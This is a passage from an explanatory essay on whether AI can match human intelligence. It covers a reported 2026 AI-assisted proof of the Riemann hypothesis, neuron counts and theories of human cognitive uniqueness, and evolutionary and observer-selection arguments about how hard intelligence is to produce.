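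A revised requirement is much less convincing if the critic does not acknowledge any progress or starts to demand revolutionary discoveries. Chen and his co-authors thought that demand unfair because few people make such discoveries. A new requirement that has no test is also a bad sign. If someone says that a machine lacks "real" insight whatever it does, they are no longer predicting what machines can do.

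The Riemann hypothesis is a useful case because people on both sides had named it in advance. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that an AI that could prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". In November 2026 he was among the first to compile the proof. Yudkowsky called the result the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Yet the proof came from a company whose best released model still fell short of a freelancer on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those who expected such a prover to be formidable at everything may have to revise their views too, though the model that helped Alpöge was unreleased.

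Some people responded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. That is possible, as Nate Soares conceded, but he replied that if the most famous problem in mathematics was easier than expected, finding radically better AI algorithms might be too. The same reply applies to anyone who says this about each ability once machines acquire it. If chess, conversation and the Riemann hypothesis were all easier than they seemed, our judgments about which tasks are beyond machines are unreliable, and the next one deserves less trust.

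## What biology says about human uniqueness

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, and only humans went on to prove theorems. If that required evolution to add a wholly new ingredient to the brain, machines might lack it too. If evolution mostly enlarged an ordinary ape brain, or changed one small thing in it, the case for a special ingredient is much weaker. Biologists have not settled the matter, which Laland and Seed (2021) write "remains poorly understood" in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*.

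### Counting neurons

Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, though nobody could name a study that had counted them. The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting a sample. Adult men's brains turned out to have about 86 billion neurons on average.

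To find out whether that number is unusual, Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, compared it with the pattern in other species. If M is the mass of a brain and N its number of neurons, then

M ∝ N^1.55 in rodents, and M ∝ N^1.06 in primates

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. Primates fit far more neurons into the same space. The primate formula was fitted without human data, so it gives a fair prediction of how many neurons a primate brain of human size should have.

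| Neurons, in billions | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

By neuron count, the human brain is an ordinary large primate brain. Its total is close to the prediction for a primate, though the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of our thinking, has about a third fewer neurons than predicted.

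In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. From the size of fossil skulls, she puts our early relatives, the australopithecines, at about the same level, *Homo erectus* at 62 billion, and Neanderthals within the modern human range. She thinks food was the main obstacle to having more neurons. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516, a quarter of the body's total. An ape living on raw plants would struggle to find the extra energy, but cooking makes food much quicker to eat and digest. If she is right, other apes did not grow brains like ours mainly because of a limit on food, which does not apply to data centres.

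### What the counts leave open

The estimate of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. But even 99 billion would be only 6 per cent above the prediction for a primate, so the uncertainty doesn't support the idea that humans have far more neurons than expected for a primate.

Elephants are a bigger problem for the 2013 chapter, which predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) reported in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Only about 6 billion of these are outside the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, whereas the human cortex alone has 16 billion. Perhaps cortical neurons are the ones that matter, as other researchers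 had suggested in 2005, but they are hard to count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex were 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others.

Some parts of the brain may also have grown more than the rest. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of a chimpanzee's. But the share is only about 10 per cent in small monkeys, so the human figure could continue a trend that began before humans existed.

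Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, object that our lineage did depart from the primate pattern. They found that the relation between brain and body size shifted when our ancestors split from the other apes, and again with humans and Neanderthals. Herculano-Houzel replies to arguments of this kind that body size is a poor basis for comparison, since gorillas may have unusually large bodies. The two findings are compatible, because a brain can be too big for its body and still have the usual number of neurons for its size. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that hominin brains grew mostly within the lifetime of each species rather than in jumps from one species to the next.

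Neuron counts are limited mainly because they give little information about how neurons are connected. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. To find out whether people think in a new way, researchers have to test thinking directly.

### More capacity or a new kind of thought

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human brains store more information and pass it between memory, attention and learning more quickly, and that this difference of degree is enough to produce differences of kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the idea with the pattern ABAB. An animal that can hold only three items in memory will never notice the pattern, while one that can hold four may see it at once. In one experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by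 imitation to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only three- and four-year-old children managed three.

Cantlon and Piantadosi criticize what they call "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability. Different researchers have proposed grammar, understanding other minds, and reasoning about relations, but these can't all be that one ability. An ability that explained language would also not obviously explain mathematics or toolmaking.

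*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) makes the best-known case that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not just in degree as Darwin thought. It argues that only people can reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, an animal shown the sample AA, a pair of identical objects, has to choose BB over CD, and one shown EF has to choose GH over JJ. But an animal could pass more simply by judging how much variety each display contains. In 2001 researchers gave a version with 16 icons per display to two baboons and two people, and all four learned it. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. The people's performance barely changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two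 icons matched, but fell to chance when they differed.

Information theory can explain this odd result. Sixteen different icons have log₂ 16 = 4 bits of variety, two different icons have log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and identical icons have none, however many there are. People seem to use the idea of sameness itself. If the baboons were instead judging variety, shrinking the display would have made "different" much harder to tell from "same", because the variety fell in the "different" displays and stayed at zero in the "same" ones.

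Critics dispute the theory on several grounds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that look towards where a person wrongly believes an object is hidden, which suggests some grasp of what others think. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the break between human and animal minds comes from external symbols, such as words, rather than from the brain. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks like a break only because all our close relatives died out. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, the difference might look gradual.

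The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky propose in their book *Why Only Us* (2016) that human language followed from a single new operation, which they call Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to something else, and so on without limit. For example, it can join "the" and "cat", then join the result to "saw". They think a small genetic change gave our ancestors this operation fairly recently.

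Penn and colleagues had already rejected a theory of this kind that Chomsky published with two biologists in 2002. They pointed out that some patients with dementia lose the ability to combine relations while their language stays largely normal, and that some people with almost no grammar can still reason about causes and other minds. Human reasoning therefore seems to involve more than grammar.

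If Berwick and Chomsky are right that Merge sets humans apart, however, a programmer can write the distinctively human part in a few lines. Programming languages have let instructions build on their own results since about 1960, and this did not make computers intelligent. Most of the difficulty of building intelligence would then lie in what Merge works with, such as memory, perception and concepts, and other animals have versions of those.

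### Toddlers and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes a battery of 16 tasks and the largest sample of great apes tested until then. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden food, and others social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone.

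*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children did much better than both species of ape. If children were more intelligent overall, they should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people are born with a particular talent for learning from others, and that much of what else distinguishes humans follows from it.

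This fits the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view, described in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. An engineer, for example, learned about algebra, steel and the decimal point from people who had learned about them from others. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy even suggested that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would not think very differently from an ape.

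The test results are less clear than the conclusion drawn from them. Human experimenters ran the tests, which may have helped the children with the social tasks. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later found that macaques and baboons scored much like apes. Baboons have only about a third as many neurons as gorillas, so either neuron count matters less than Herculano-Houzel thinks or the battery is too coarse to pick up real differences. The children were also only two and a half, and a tie at that age doesn't show that the two species would still score alike if the children were ten, even without schooling.

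Even so, cultural learning probably explains a good part of the gap, which has mixed implications for AI. Language models train on the written part of human culture, so they get in a few months what took people thousands of years to build. That may be why they became so capable without anything like a human childhood. But people also add to culture by trying things out and correcting one another, and a model that has absorbed culture may not be able to add to it. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that models have some of this ability, at least where a computer can check their work.

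### Why a real break would not exclude machines

If Penn and colleagues are right, a sharp line separates human minds from all others. Darwin seems to have thought that this would seriously undermine his theory. According to Elmore, he held that natural selection could not have produced the human mind if human and animal minds were discontinuous. A defender of special human powers might accept that inference and conclude that something other than natural selection produced our minds.

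The inference is a bad one, because gradual changes can have sudden effects. Water gets gradually hotter and then boils, and a memory that grows by one item can suddenly take in a new pattern. Penn and colleagues, who make the leading case for a break in nature, insist that there are "no unbridgeable gaps in evolution". Their case is a theory about which program the brain runs. They argue that people come closer than other animals to a physical symbol system, which is a device that combines symbols by rules, as an ordinary computer does. They also use neural network models to suggest how a brain might do this.

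Being the only animal with an ability is also weak evidence that machines can't have it. Elephants are the only living animals with trunks like theirs, but that doesn't mean engineers can't build a flexible arm. Machines also have wheels, which no large animal has. Comparisons between species can show that an ability is rare in nature, but they exclude anything that did not evolve.

### The evolution argument

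Biology also offers a more direct argument for AI, which Chalmers states in two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Designers should be able to produce intelligence faster than evolution did, because they can plan and understand what they are making. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers lists several ways to resist the second premise, such as arguing that evolution might have relied on a history too complicated to repeat or on an enormous amount of luck.

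Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In one, engineers would literally rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at any time have about 10^25 neurons between them, and that nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is

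10^25 × 10^3 × (3 × 10^16) = 3 × 10^44 operations

This is about 3 × 10^18 times as many as today's largest training runs use. Engineers could manage with far fewer by selecting for intelligence alone, since evolution also had to work on immune systems, digestion and everything else a body needs. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the savings would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25, so this version of the argument proves little.

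The other version of the argument is only that the problem can't be too difficult if a blind process solved it. This version doesn't depend on any particular amount of computing power, but it works only if evolution was likely to succeed.

### The observer selection objection

We can't check that assumption just by noticing that we exist. Suppose a billion planets have life, and that it seems equally likely beforehand that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

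| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that intelligence evolves on a living planet | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Planets where it evolves | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Share of intelligent species that find it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

We can't tell which hypothesis is true from the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, because under either one, everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Similarly, a lottery winner who has never met another player can't work out the odds from having won. If an astronomer instead picked one living planet at random and found intelligence there, the easy hypothesis would become 100,000 times as likely as the hard one.

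The two hypotheses stay equally likely if we reason as though we were a random sample of all the observers who actually exist, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, our existence should also make us favour hypotheses with more observers. The easy hypothesis has 100,000 times as many intelligent species, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely as the other, just as it did for the astronomer.

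The second principle would rescue the evolution argument. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that anyone who accepts it, and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, has to become certain that we live in one. Many people would rather look for better evidence than use such a principle to settle a question in biology.

### Evidence from other animals and from timing

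The objection doesn't apply to intelligence in other lineages, because our existence guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent. The last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Since fairly advanced intelligence has evolved several times, it is probably not very hard to evolve once an animal has a nervous system.

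Human intelligence could still have required extraordinary luck at two stages. One is before the animals' last common ancestor, since they all inherited nerve cells from it. The other is between crows or elephants and ourselves, because no other living species has reached the human level. That absence is weak evidence, though, since the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Octopus or crow brains may also be unable to reach the human level however much they grow, much as a chess program doesn't turn into a general thinker.

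The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared rather late in the period when Earth can support life, which lasts about 5.5 billion years and has about 1.1 billion left. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we are among the lucky exceptions.

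Human intelligence probably took only a few very unlikely steps to evolve, which limits how lucky we were. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. We arrived about four-fifths of the way through Earth's. If there were seven hard steps, intelligence would arrive at least that early on 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets. With 100 steps, it would do so on about two in ten billion.

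Those few steps would also be scattered across billions of years. If there were seven and the last came with humans, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our split from chimpanzees is under 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. The calculation doesn't show how hard any such step was. On planets where intelligent life evolves, a step that would normally take a trillion years has to happen about as fast as one that would normally take ten billion, because otherwise there would be no observers.

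In the model, steps happen in sequence and at a constant rate, which is a drastic simplification. The model also leaves out the possibility that most planets might quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never reach the human level and that crowds out better ones. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineers could get stuck in the same way, which is close to Sutton's fear about language models. However, engineers can start again more easily than evolution can.

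### Hard to find or impossible to build

The observer selection objection is the best argument from biology for pessimism about AI, but it concerns only how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in the universe, it evolved from ordinary matter, so it is possible. Comparisons between people and other animals don't show that machines can never have it either. The proposed differences are more neurons, a better memory, a talent for learning from others, or perhaps one new operation, and engineers can already give machines some version of each.

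It is much less clear how hard the rest will be to find. A step that took evolution extraordinary luck might also take researchers a very long time. But researchers, unlike evolution, have billions of working brains to study and copy, along with everything people have written. Language models have already learned grammar and a good deal of mathematics from that writing, which suggests that the part of intelligence found only in humans may not be the hardest to reproduce. Machines still handle objects clumsily and learn slowly from experience, and animals did both well long before humans existed.
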